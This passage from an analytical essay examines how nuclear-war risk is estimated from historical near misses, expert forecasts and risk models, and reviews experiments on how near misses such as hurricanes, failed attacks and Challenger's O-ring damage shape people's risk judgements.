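The formula also gives every near miss the same weight. A false alarm that officers dismiss in six minutes counts as much as a submarine captain calling for a nuclear torpedo. Applying the NRC's approach would mean assigning each event its own probability of escalation, adding up those probabilities and dividing the total by the number of years.

Here are two lists of ten near misses, with probabilities invented for illustration. On the first, one event had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war and the other nine had a 1% chance each:

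(0.10 + 9 × 0.01)/81 ≈ 0.23% a year

On the second, one event had a 1% chance and the other nine had a 0.01% chance each:

(0.01 + 9 × 0.0001)/81 ≈ 0.013% a year

The two lists have the same number of events, but the first estimate is 17 times the second. Over a century, the first implies about a 21% chance of nuclear war and the second about 1.3%. The worst event accounts for more than half of the risk on the first list and more than 90% on the second, much as two losses of power dominated the risk in the NRC's decade.

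A single secret incident with a high chance of catastrophe would therefore matter more than many with a low chance. If archives revealed fifty more incidents with a 0.01% chance each, the first estimate would rise only from 0.23% to 0.24%. One more incident with a 10% chance would instead raise it to 0.36%.

For real incidents, someone has to estimate the probabilities. One of the two officers involved in the 1962 incident on the submarine B-59 reportedly wanted to fire its nuclear torpedo. If the reports are right, Hellman suggests, a probability of around 25% for its use would not be unreasonable. Spread over 81 years, that probability adds 0.31% a year to the risk of nuclear use. Someone who agrees with Svetlana Savranskaya that the submarine never came close to firing might say 1%, which would reduce the contribution to 0.012% a year. So a dispute about what a few men said on one submarine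 can affect the estimate more than whether the list of incidents has ten entries or sixty. Even the higher figure is only for the use of one torpedo at sea, and a wider nuclear war would need at least one more step.

Hellman's reasoning is also weak evidence for 25%. It relies on a sample of two officers from an incident that is famous because one of them reportedly wanted to fire.

The clean record limits how high these judgements can go. If each of sixty near misses had had a 10% chance of escalating, the chance that none would escalate would have been about 0.2%, so nobody can reasonably claim that most of the incidents in Baum and colleagues' collection were that close. A single event at 10%, or even at Kennedy's "between one in three and even", is compatible with the record. The record does little to distinguish between low probabilities. Sixty near misses at 1% each would all have ended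 peacefully 55% of the time, and sixty at 0.01% would have done so 99% of the time, so the record favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

An engineer who doubts a pump's estimated failure rate can test more pumps. Hellman admits that crises are harder to assess because they vary by degrees, whereas a pump either works or doesn't. It is often difficult to say which of two crises was more dangerous. For steps toward nuclear war that have never occurred, he suggests looking at war games and at how often non-nuclear deterrence has failed. In 2018 the general in charge of American nuclear forces described an exercise that ended in global nuclear war. But players may escalate more readily than real leaders would, because their families aren't at risk. They also don't face the exhaustion and fear of a real crisis, so games could instead understate the danger.

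### Fixed ratios

If there were a fixed ratio of near misses to disasters, engineers would not need to judge each case. The best-known such ratio is Heinrich's triangle, published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance. He wrote that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody.

*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a post on an internet forum, applies the idea to nuclear war and other global catastrophes. It cites a range of 50 to 100 near misses per accident from several industries, and other surveys that give 300, 600 and 3,000. It uses 100, on the grounds that the danger with the fewest near misses per disaster will dominate the total risk. It assumes about one near miss a year and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

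A reader replied with a calculation showing that the estimate can vary by a factor of 300 using inputs within the range under discussion. He assumed that the world would spend 63 years of each century in a cold war. With one near miss a year and a ratio of 100 to 1, the chance of a nuclear winter came to 63% per century. With a near miss every ten years and a ratio of 3,000 to 1, it came to 0.21%.

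The ratio of near misses to accidents depends on what people count as a near miss. The Concorde had 57 documented tyre failures before its one crash, but only six of those punctured a tank, so the ratio was either 57 to 1 or 6 to 1. Before the crash, no ratio could be calculated because there had been no accident. At American nuclear power stations, a ratio of 100 to 1 would mean that the average precursor had a 1% chance of damaging the core. But 72 of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 scored below 0.01%, so for each of those the ratio would be more than 10,000 to 1.

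We can also check the 100-to-1 ratio against the absence of nuclear war. With sixty near misses, the ratio implies a 55% chance of no war, so the absence of one since 1945 would be unsurprising. But in the comments, the post's writer guesses that we know of only about one nuclear near miss in ten. With six hundred near misses, each with a 1% chance of war, the chance of no war would be only about 1 in 400. The post's summary suggests that we may live in such an improbable world. It seems more likely to me that the unknown incidents were mostly minor, or that the ratio is wrong for nuclear war.

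A fixed ratio can also mislead managers into thinking that halving the number of small incidents will halve the number of disasters. That is true only if both arise from the same chain of events. A power station could eliminate most of its minor mistakes with valves and remain just as vulnerable to a storm that cuts off its electricity.

### Why aviation can learn from its near misses

Aviation investigators have enough incidents to study each type separately, so they don't need a universal ratio. Airlines fly similar aircraft many times a day, so a fault that threatens one flight will probably turn up on others. Investigators can find the part that failed, change it across the fleet and see whether the fault becomes rarer.

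Nuclear deterrence provides far fewer near misses from which to estimate probabilities. Bennett counts 13 well-documented contexts in which accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons nearly happened, while American power stations filed 165 event reports in 2024. Bringing the upper limit on an escalation probability down to 1% requires 299 near misses without a disaster. That would take about 1,860 years at Bennett's rate of 13 in 81 years, and about 400 years even at a rate of 60 in 81 years. An industry with 299 comparable incidents a year could reach that limit in one year, then repair the fault and measure the difference the next year.

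The nuclear incidents aren't very comparable either. A faulty chip in Colorado, a bomber breaking up over North Carolina and a research rocket off Norway have few steps in common, and fixing the chip would not have made the other two less likely. Analysts who group the incidents get a larger sample but learn less about any particular danger, and if they separate them, most of the groups contain only one or two cases.

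Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons also differ in how failures are reported. American law requires reactor operators to report certain events, and the NRC keeps its precursor analysis independent of the staff who grant licences. It sends the analyses to the operators, so one plant can learn from a failure at another. A country that finds a weakness in its own missile-warning system is unlikely to publish it, because its enemies would learn of it too.

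Concorde had some of the same difficulties, even though it was an airliner. The BEA noted that experience with the aircraft was particularly limited because so few were in service and they flew so little. Some of its systems also malfunctioned more often than those of other aircraft. The BEA therefore recommended that regulators, manufacturers and airlines put more effort into analysing incidents and correct faults faster.

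A larger fleet might have revealed the weakness in the fuel tank earlier, through a partial rupture or a small fire. One of its aircraft might also have crashed earlier, since more flights would have given the full chain of failures more chances to occur. Airlines have learned a great deal from near misses, but also from wreckage. The BEA worked out how the tank had burst only because it could examine a piece found on the runway and others from the crash site.

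## Risk models and expert forecasts of nuclear war

Published estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war run from about 0.02% to more than 2%. Some come from models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps, and others from asking specialists for an estimate. Baum and colleagues searched the literature in 2018 and found only nine studies that had modelled or quantified the probability. In one of them, Lundgren (2013) estimated how likely nuclear war had been in earlier decades. Another, from 1989, assumes that the probability falls by a fixed amount every year.

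### The estimates side by side

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists so far, which questioned 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The paper also collects the results of four earlier surveys. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how imagined crises would escalate.

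The table gives median answers for the surveys. The annual figures in brackets assume the risk is the same every year, so a 5% chance over about 21 years becomes 0.25% a year.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model | Cuban-type crisis leads to full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | One year | Four steps multiplied | 0.02–0.5% | A few past events show the future rate of crises |
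| Hellman, later argument | Full-scale nuclear war | One year | Upper and lower bounds | About 1%, range 0.3–3% | 0.1% is too low |
| Tetlock's survey, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | To 2047 | 11 experts | 29% (0.7%) | Eleven people can judge 50 years ahead |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 10 years | 79 experts | 20% (2.2%) | Everyone understood "attack" in the same way |
| PS21 poll, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | To 2030, or 25 years | 50 experts | 5–6.8% (0.2–0.5%) | Experts can judge an unprecedented death toll |
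| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by at least 10% | To 2100 | 12 experts, 88 superforecasters | Experts 8% (0.11%), superforecasters 4% (0.05%) | Forecasters can judge 78 years ahead |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths within five years | To 2045 | 110 experts, 41 superforecasters | Experts 5% (0.25%), superforecasters 1% (0.05%) | Skill at short-range questions carries over |
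| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | Nuclear attack on a US state | One imagined crisis with China | Each participant's steps multiplied | From 9% to about 1 in 10²¹ | People can judge each step separately |

The 2015 poll's row contains a range because Williams and colleagues report the result as 5% over 25 years in their text and as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. They also surveyed 401 members of the American public, whose median estimate was 10% by 2045, twice the experts' figure. The Carnegie estimates cannot be converted to annual probabilities because they assume that a crisis has already begun.

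### Multiplying the steps

Baum and colleagues set out the equation that Hellman used in 2008:

annual rate of war = 0.06 × 0.33 × P₂ × P₃

Hellman's estimate multiplies four numbers. The first is how often events occur that could set off a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman cited three such events: the Cuban crisis, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The second is the chance that such an event grows into a full crisis. The third, P₂, is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the fourth, P₃, is the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. There is no record from which to estimate P₂ or P₃, so Hellman let both range from 10% to 50%. The product is a chance of full-scale war from such a crisis of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

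The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, and all of the difference comes from the two steps that Hellman had to judge. Baum and colleagues think he should have used ranges for the first two numbers as well, since with slightly different luck there might have been no starting events, or six. Hellman also later recalled that his lower value for P₂ had been 1%, which would reduce the lowest estimate to 0.002%.

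In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler applied the same method to false alarms between the United States and Russia. They multiplied the annual rate of false alarms by the chances that an alarm passes each later stage of the American warning procedure and leads to a decision to launch. They did this separately for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary alarms and terrorist nuclear explosions that a government mistakes for an enemy attack.

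Treating calm periods and crises separately can change a risk model's result a great deal. If crises take up 1% of the time and leaders are 100 times as likely to act on a false alarm during one, about half of the total risk falls in that 1%.

### Hellman's argument for 1% a year

Hellman (2020) made a simpler argument in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, written for the National Academies' study of nuclear risk. He tried to find the right power of ten for the risk by ruling out the values on either side.

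Hellman began by ruling out an annual risk of 10%. This step rests on evidence, since it uses only the record without nuclear war and simple multiplication. The record supports a stricter 95% upper limit of 3.6% a year, slightly above the top of his final range.

The lower bound, 0.1% a year, is based on the roughly 15 major crises that Hellman expects in a thousand years. That figure has some evidence behind it, but only a single crisis in 66 years. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is 0.4 to 84 crises in a thousand years.

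His claim that at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war is a judgement based on his reading of what nearly went wrong in 1962. The next table shows how much depends on it.

| Chance that each crisis ends in nuclear war | Chance of at least one war in 15 crises | Annual risk from such crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 79% | 0.15% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.75% |

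Hellman's argument that 0.1% a year is too low has a gap. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to a 63% chance of war over a thousand years, so someone who accepted that figure would also expect at least one of the 15 crises to end in war. To show that 0.1% is too low, Hellman needs each crisis to have more than about a 7% chance of ending in war. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, about two in three would have to end in war, which is above Kennedy's highest estimate.

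Hellman could answer that most of the danger lies outside the 15 major crises. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10% of the total risk since 1955, which leaves room for a great deal of risk in other years, and he lists six lesser crises between 2001 and 2016. That answer may well be right, but then the case for 1% depends on how dangerous those lesser crises were, and the major ones do little to support it.

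He also reports informally polling about 1,000 people over ten years. The vast majority agreed that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low. The poll shows that his judgement is widely shared, but not that it's correct, since few of those people can have had information about the risk that he lacked.

Hellman's 1% estimate is much higher than most of his 2008 range because the earlier model covered only one route to war and, Hellman says, he chose conservative numbers then to avoid seeming alarmist. He now tries to be as accurate as he can. He has also merged the first two steps of the old equation into a single rate of major crises, because fewer numbers leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

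Hellman's conclusion does not depend heavily on the exact lower bound. Even a risk of 0.1% a year would come to almost 10% over a century, which he considers unacceptable for an event that could destroy civilisation.

### Fourteen scenarios and no number

Baum and colleagues wanted a model that included every important route to nuclear war. They start from a simple picture in which each nuclear-armed state has an inclination to use its nuclear weapons that rises and falls with events, and the state attacks only if this inclination crosses a threshold. The threshold depends partly on the leader's attitude and on whether the state has other weapons that could do the same job. Nobody can observe the inclination or the threshold directly, so an analyst has to treat both as uncertain and estimate how likely the inclination is to cross the threshold.

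Their model has two branches:

annual rate of nuclear war = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

In the first branch, λ_T is how often a state faces a serious threat without believing it is under nuclear attack, and P_T is the chance that it responds by striking first. This branch contains six scenarios because the threat can be a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without war, and each can escalate intentionally or inadvertently.

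In the second branch, λ_F is how often a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun, and P_F is the chance that it then "retaliates". This branch covers the other eight scenarios, which include faults and human errors in the warning system, exercises and other harmless events that look like an attack, and real explosions that leaders blame on the wrong country.

Tension between states tends to raise all four numbers. Each branch multiplies two of them, so if a crisis doubled each number, the rate of war would quadruple. Some incidents also belong to both branches. In October 1962 the United States might have invaded Cuba, and in the same crisis it briefly mistook a satellite for a missile heading for Florida.

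Baum and colleagues did not estimate any probabilities. They said that doing so at that stage would take considerable guesswork and that the estimates would probably be quite mistaken. Their 60 historical incidents could in principle supply the data, but someone would first have to score how close each one came to nuclear war.

Hellman's 2008 equation needs only four numbers, but it leaves out India and Pakistan, North Korea and every false alarm outside a Cuban-type crisis, so it must understate the total risk. A model with 14 scenarios needs at least 28, even if each scenario has only a rate and a probability, and most would be guesses. I think declining to estimate them was reasonable for a first paper, though it leaves governments relying on guesses that nobody has written down.

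The structure is still useful without numbers. It shows, for instance, that even perfect deterrence would leave the second branch in place.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because the surveys define the event differently. A single weapon used in combat would count in Tetlock's survey but almost certainly not in the 2015 poll, which required a death toll higher than the Second World War's. The wording of the Lugar survey, which has the highest annual figure, doesn't seem to exclude a terrorist bomb.

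But differences in definition explain less of the variation between forecasts than they should. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2050, or roughly 800 million deaths. In the survey by Williams and colleagues two years later, superforecasters gave a 1% probability of more than 10 million deaths by 2045. The far lower threshold should be more likely to be met, even with five fewer years. The two groups weren't identical and the world had changed a little, but people seem to pick a small number that feels right and not adjust it much for the size of the event.

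Estimates also vary widely when forecasters use the same definition. According to the Carnegie Endowment, in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%.

Much of this disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. In the Carnegie workshops, participants considered crises that had already killed 25 people and estimated the chance of each further step: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step produces a 100,000-fold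 difference in the final estimate.

Participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate to all-out war. On average, each thought there was a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would come about through the path they considered most likely, out of 16 possible. Yet for every crisis, the group named at least five different paths as the most likely, so they can't all have been right to be so confident. Their estimates also implied more confidence than they had shown in discussion, where most of them had stressed how hard escalation is to predict.

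The annual estimates probably depend most on how close past crises came to nuclear war. If a major crisis occurs once every 66 years, Bundy's estimate of a 1% chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis implies a risk of about 0.015% a year from such crises. Kennedy's "between one in three and even", read as the chance of nuclear war, implies 0.5–0.8% a year, which is at least 33 times as high.

Forecasts also depend partly on people's starting assumptions. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, participants with low forecasts pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945, while those with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts and the collapse of arms control. Both groups knew about the clean record but gave it different weight. In the earlier calculations, different reasonable priors gave estimates of annual risk from 0.03% to 1.2% for the same 81 years.

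Different beliefs about deterrence do not appear to explain the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' views on deterrence, or on whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation. In the Carnegie workshops, participants' estimates likewise showed no relationship to their fields.

### Can anyone score these forecasts?

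Forecasters usually show their skill by making many predictions and comparing them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Some forecasts of nuclear use can already be scored. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper whose AI forecast depends partly on the odds of war, lists several from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On 4 October, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this within 12 months at 16%. On 18 November, the company Good Judgment put it at 5%. Russia did not use one, so Samotsvety's Brier score is 0.026 and Good Judgment's is 0.0025.

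The outcome only slightly favours Good Judgment's lower forecast. It was 95% likely if Good Judgment was right and 84% likely if Samotsvety was, a ratio of 1.13 to 1. A forecast of 0% would have scored better than either, and would continue to do so until a nuclear weapon exploded. The decade covered by the Lugar survey also passed without a nuclear attack, but this is weak evidence against the experts' forecast because they had given that outcome an 80% chance.

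The forecasts for 2045 are even harder to test. If no catastrophe happens by then, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 5% by about 1.04 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 73 such periods without a catastrophe, or about 1,500 years. A catastrophe would favour the experts by five to one.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also have a problem with small probabilities. If a bet on nuclear use within a year costs 5 cents and pays a dollar, a trader who thinks the risk is close to zero can take the other side for 95 cents and earn about 5% by the end of the year. When interest rates are around 5%, as they were in 2023, a bank would pay the same, so the price may stay at 5 cents even if hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high.

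In one of two attempts to avoid the long wait, Williams and colleagues asked experts about events that might happen sooner, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, to which the median expert gave a 25% chance. The outcomes will show who is good at forecasting the early steps, but not who is right about how likely a war over Taiwan is to lead to 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

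The study also used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predict the median forecast of the study's experts and score better the closer they come. An earlier experiment found that this can produce forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded for matching the truth. But if the experts share a mistake, the best scores will go to people who predict that mistake.

There is no good way to tell whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The superforecasters' track record comes mostly from questions that resolved within six months. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but earlier studies found that specialists tend to be more pessimistic than skilled forecasters about the events they study.

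Someone who trusts all the experts equally should use the average of their forecasts, rather than the median, for decisions based on expected deaths. The median, 5%, is the figure usually quoted. But a quarter of the experts gave at least 18.5%, so the average must be above 6%, wherever the answers fell within their quartiles.

### What the National Academies concluded

The US Congress asked for an independent study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The study's first report, published by the National Academies in 2023, found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either. Analysts often have only expert opinion, so anyone using their results needs to know which experts supplied the numbers and what biases they may have had. The report also warned that leaving out whole classes of scenario would understate the risk.

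The committee accepted order-of-magnitude estimates like Hellman's as one method among several, but doubted whether a figure for the overall risk would help policy. The uncertainties are large, and two leaders given the same figure may differ in how much risk they will accept. The committee saw more value in narrower questions, such as which of two investments would reduce a risk more.

In a second report later that year, the National Academies found that the US government had many analyses of particular parts of the problem but few of the overall risk, partly because each agency studies what it needs for its own work. They concluded that the government must prioritize assessing the risks of nuclear weapons use specifically, since its strategy now mixes nuclear deterrence with many other goals. A National Academies committee that included Scott Sagan published an expanded version in 2024.

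Hellman disagrees about the order of work. He thinks we have to know the level of risk first, because a reform that would be reckless if the risk were 0.0001% a year might be sensible if it were 1%. Both positions have some merit, and which one applies depends on the decision.

### Making decisions with a wide range

Some decisions would be the same for every estimate in the range. Hellman asks what level of risk would be acceptable. If the answer is 0.0001% a year, even the lowest figure from his 2008 model is far too high, and a government doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 0.05% or 1% before acting.

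People who disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war may still support the same spending decision. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25%, and that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of getting it from 15% to 25%. Using the experts' median risk of 5% and a toll of 10 million deaths, the funding would save an expected 12,500 lives, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians were a 15% cut, a rise from 10% to 18% and a 1% risk, which gives 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions and use the minimum death toll. But a government willing to pay $420,000 to save a life could justify the funding on either group's estimates.

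The range of estimates is much less useful for judging a measure such as high alert, which reduces one danger while increasing another. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030 and a 1% chance of a deliberate one. The superforecasters gave 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. The two groups therefore disagree about which danger is greater, and averaging their estimates of total risk wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

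In a crisis, leaders may have to act on such estimates within days. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops near Kherson. The estimate apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Forecasters can now respond quickly too. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes a group that delivered forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran.

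An estimate made quickly can still be poor. The Carnegie paper advises leaders to ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and to ask advisers, separately if possible, which path to nuclear war they think is most likely. Two advisers may both put the risk of nuclear war at 5%, but one may fear that the enemy will panic about losing its missiles while the other fears that it will doubt American resolve. The first would want to reassure the enemy and the second would want to threaten it, so a leader who heard only the number would not know that they disagreed.

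## Experiments on how people respond to near misses

People who disagree about the risk of nuclear war are often looking at the same near misses. Analysts can calculate how far a near miss should change an estimate of risk, but experiments suggest that people often respond differently. Most of these experiments come from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who study space missions, hurricanes and terrorism. In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley (2023) asks why organisations so often fail to use near misses to prevent disasters. Bad leadership is sometimes to blame, but Tinsley thinks more basic psychological factors also contribute.

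### One set of decisions, three endings

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager was short of time and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the story had three endings. In one the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused trouble and only luck saved the mission, and in the third the mission failed.

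Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and they rated the manager whose mission failed significantly differently from both. Yet in the near miss and the failure alike, the manager had ignored a flaw that turned out to be real, and only luck made the outcomes differ. Psychologists call this mistake outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome rather than by what the person knew at the time. NASA staff and students all showed this bias, so working with dangerous technology did not prevent it.

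### Calculated risk and felt risk

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to keep driving when a storm might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, on screens reproduced in the paper's *Electronic Companion* (Dillon and Tinsley 2008). One of the two groups also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Students' payoffs depended on their performance.

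The participants who knew about the near misses made riskier choices. A single harmless outcome should usually change an estimate of risk only a little, so learning from experience seems a weak justification for those choices.

Dillon and Tinsley found that this kind of updating did not fully explain the results. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that people work out probabilities by following rules, whereas feelings of danger come from associations, which are reassuring when an event ended well.

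If that is right, surveys of nuclear experts could miss an important change. An official might put the annual probability of nuclear war at 1% every year for twenty years, while becoming less and less willing to pay for a better warning system.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) turned from spacecraft to household decisions in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Members of the public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters were both less likely to buy flood insurance if they had information about a near miss. According to a summary on Newswise, some bought less cover and others bought none.

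In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate as a hurricane approached. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect of the near miss. This result is harder to explain as sensible learning, because participants who believed that probability had no reason to care that an earlier storm had spared the house.

### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

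The same event can also alarm people. Suppose a storm brings down a tree a metre from a house. The owner may conclude that the house is in a safe spot, or that a slightly different wind would have brought the tree down on it. Dillon and Tinsley call a near miss resilient if people see it as a disaster that did not happen, and vulnerable if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested the distinction between resilient and vulnerable near misses in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. The three tasks involved decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and running a deep-water oil rig with a storm on the way. Some participants had much more experience of such hazards than others. Across the tasks, people who read about a resilient near miss underestimated the danger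 and took more risks, while reading about a vulnerable near miss counteracted this effect.

Officials in Washington split in a similar way over the 1979 false alarm at NORAD. Defense Secretary Harold Brown was reassured that the system had caught its own error, but Marshal Shulman at the State Department was disturbed by how often such errors happened.

Dillon, in *Close encounters*, thinks that a resilient near miss comforts people by weakening their sense of danger, or of how bad the consequences would be, without changing how likely they think a disaster is. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, measured two other possible causes in a hurricane experiment. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same whatever they had read. But those who had read about a harmless near miss were more optimistic, and their optimism helped to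 explain why they took fewer precautions. These explanations are compatible but distinct, since a person can be hopeful about escaping a disaster and still expect it to be terrible.

Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, studied how people come to see an event as resilient or vulnerable. They conclude that experience of a hazard can lead people to either view, and that behaviour depends heavily on how people interpret that experience.

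### Failed terrorist attacks

In May 2010 somebody left a car bomb in New York's Times Square. It ignited but did not explode, and the mayor said the city had been very lucky. Do people keep remembering that they were lucky after an event like this?

In *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) tracked reactions to failed attacks in one field study and two laboratory studies. As time passed, people thought the attempt had come less close to succeeding, which partly explained why their fear of similar attacks also fell. Fear of terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it.

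The fading sense of closeness is a problem for anyone who relies on recollections of the Cold War. In the months after a bomb fails to go off, people come to think that it was less likely to explode, even though the facts about the bomb have not changed. Something similar may have happened to McGeorge Bundy, who years after the Cuban missile crisis put the risk of nuclear war at about one in 100. But he may equally have learned something in those years that justified a low figure, and the experiments did not test people who had managed a crisis themselves.

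The same study found that people struggle to judge a near miss without other cases to compare it with. Two people who know of different earlier attempts can therefore disagree about how close a new one came. The same would apply to nuclear alarms. An officer who dismissed several false alarms last year may hardly notice the next one, though it might seem extraordinary to someone who has heard only of Stanislav Petrov.

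### Narrow wins in basketball

Participants in experiments usually have little at stake. Professional basketball coaches make real decisions, get quick feedback and can lose their jobs over the results, so they are a useful comparison. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when coaches change their strategy. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one point, so a sensible coach would react to both results in much the same way.

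Basketball coaches are more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow or expected. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports that, in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a loss. Coaches also respond to luck. Their players can't affect how many free throws an opponent makes, but when opponents make 80% instead of 70%, the coach is half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game, according to Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014).

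Coaches treat a lucky win as a success, which is consistent with the ratings of the NASA manager. The basketball study also found that coaches change too much after a narrow loss, a mistake the hurricane experiments did not look for. BYU News, from the researchers' own university, reports an estimate that hasty changes cause about one extra loss per team each season. An organisation may therefore do too little after a near miss and then too much after an accident, even when the two had the same cause.

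### Hurricane Dorian

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to strike Florida. It grew into a Category 5 hurricane, the most powerful category, but turned away before reaching the state. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports telephone interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days of greatest danger. The researchers questioned 255 of them again several months later.

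The researchers measured worry about floods, concern about the consequences, the perceived probability of a flood and the expected cost of repairs. All four fell after the storm missed, but only the fall in worry was statistically significant. Average worry dropped slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4. The p-value was 0.017, which means that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 1.7% of the time if worry had not really changed. Even the fall in worry is weak evidence, because testing four measures makes it more likely that at least one will seem significant by chance, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125.

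The pattern still fits Dillon and Tinsley's explanation fairly well, since people worried less without significantly lowering their estimate of the probability. During the threat, people were also more worried and concerned when the storm was stronger, but their estimate of the probability of flooding hardly changed.

In other respects the survey supports the experiments less. Concern, which is also a feeling, did not fall significantly. Willingness to take risks stayed stable in the 2015 experiment, but the Florida residents became much less averse to risk after the storm, with their average score falling from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. The survey also had no comparison group of people who were never threatened. People worry more while a hurricane is heading for them, so their worry might have fallen just as much without a near-miss effect.

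The survey also did not test whether the residents would prepare less for the next storm. An older study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which Dillon describes, examined behaviour during two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents left before the first, Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. A near miss may influence real households less than it influences people reading a short written scenario, because households also have fresh forecasts, official orders and neighbours to consider.

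### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close each joint, the second as a backup to the first.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted seven of those flights on which hot gas had damaged O-rings or leaked past them. The designers had not expected this to happen at all. In 1985, gas burned through a first ring and began to erode the backup.

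On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold stiffened the rubber O-rings and advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had trouble proving their case partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched on warm days. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found signs of O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The air was close to freezing at launch. NASA had useful evidence from its near misses, but the launch decision did not reflect it.

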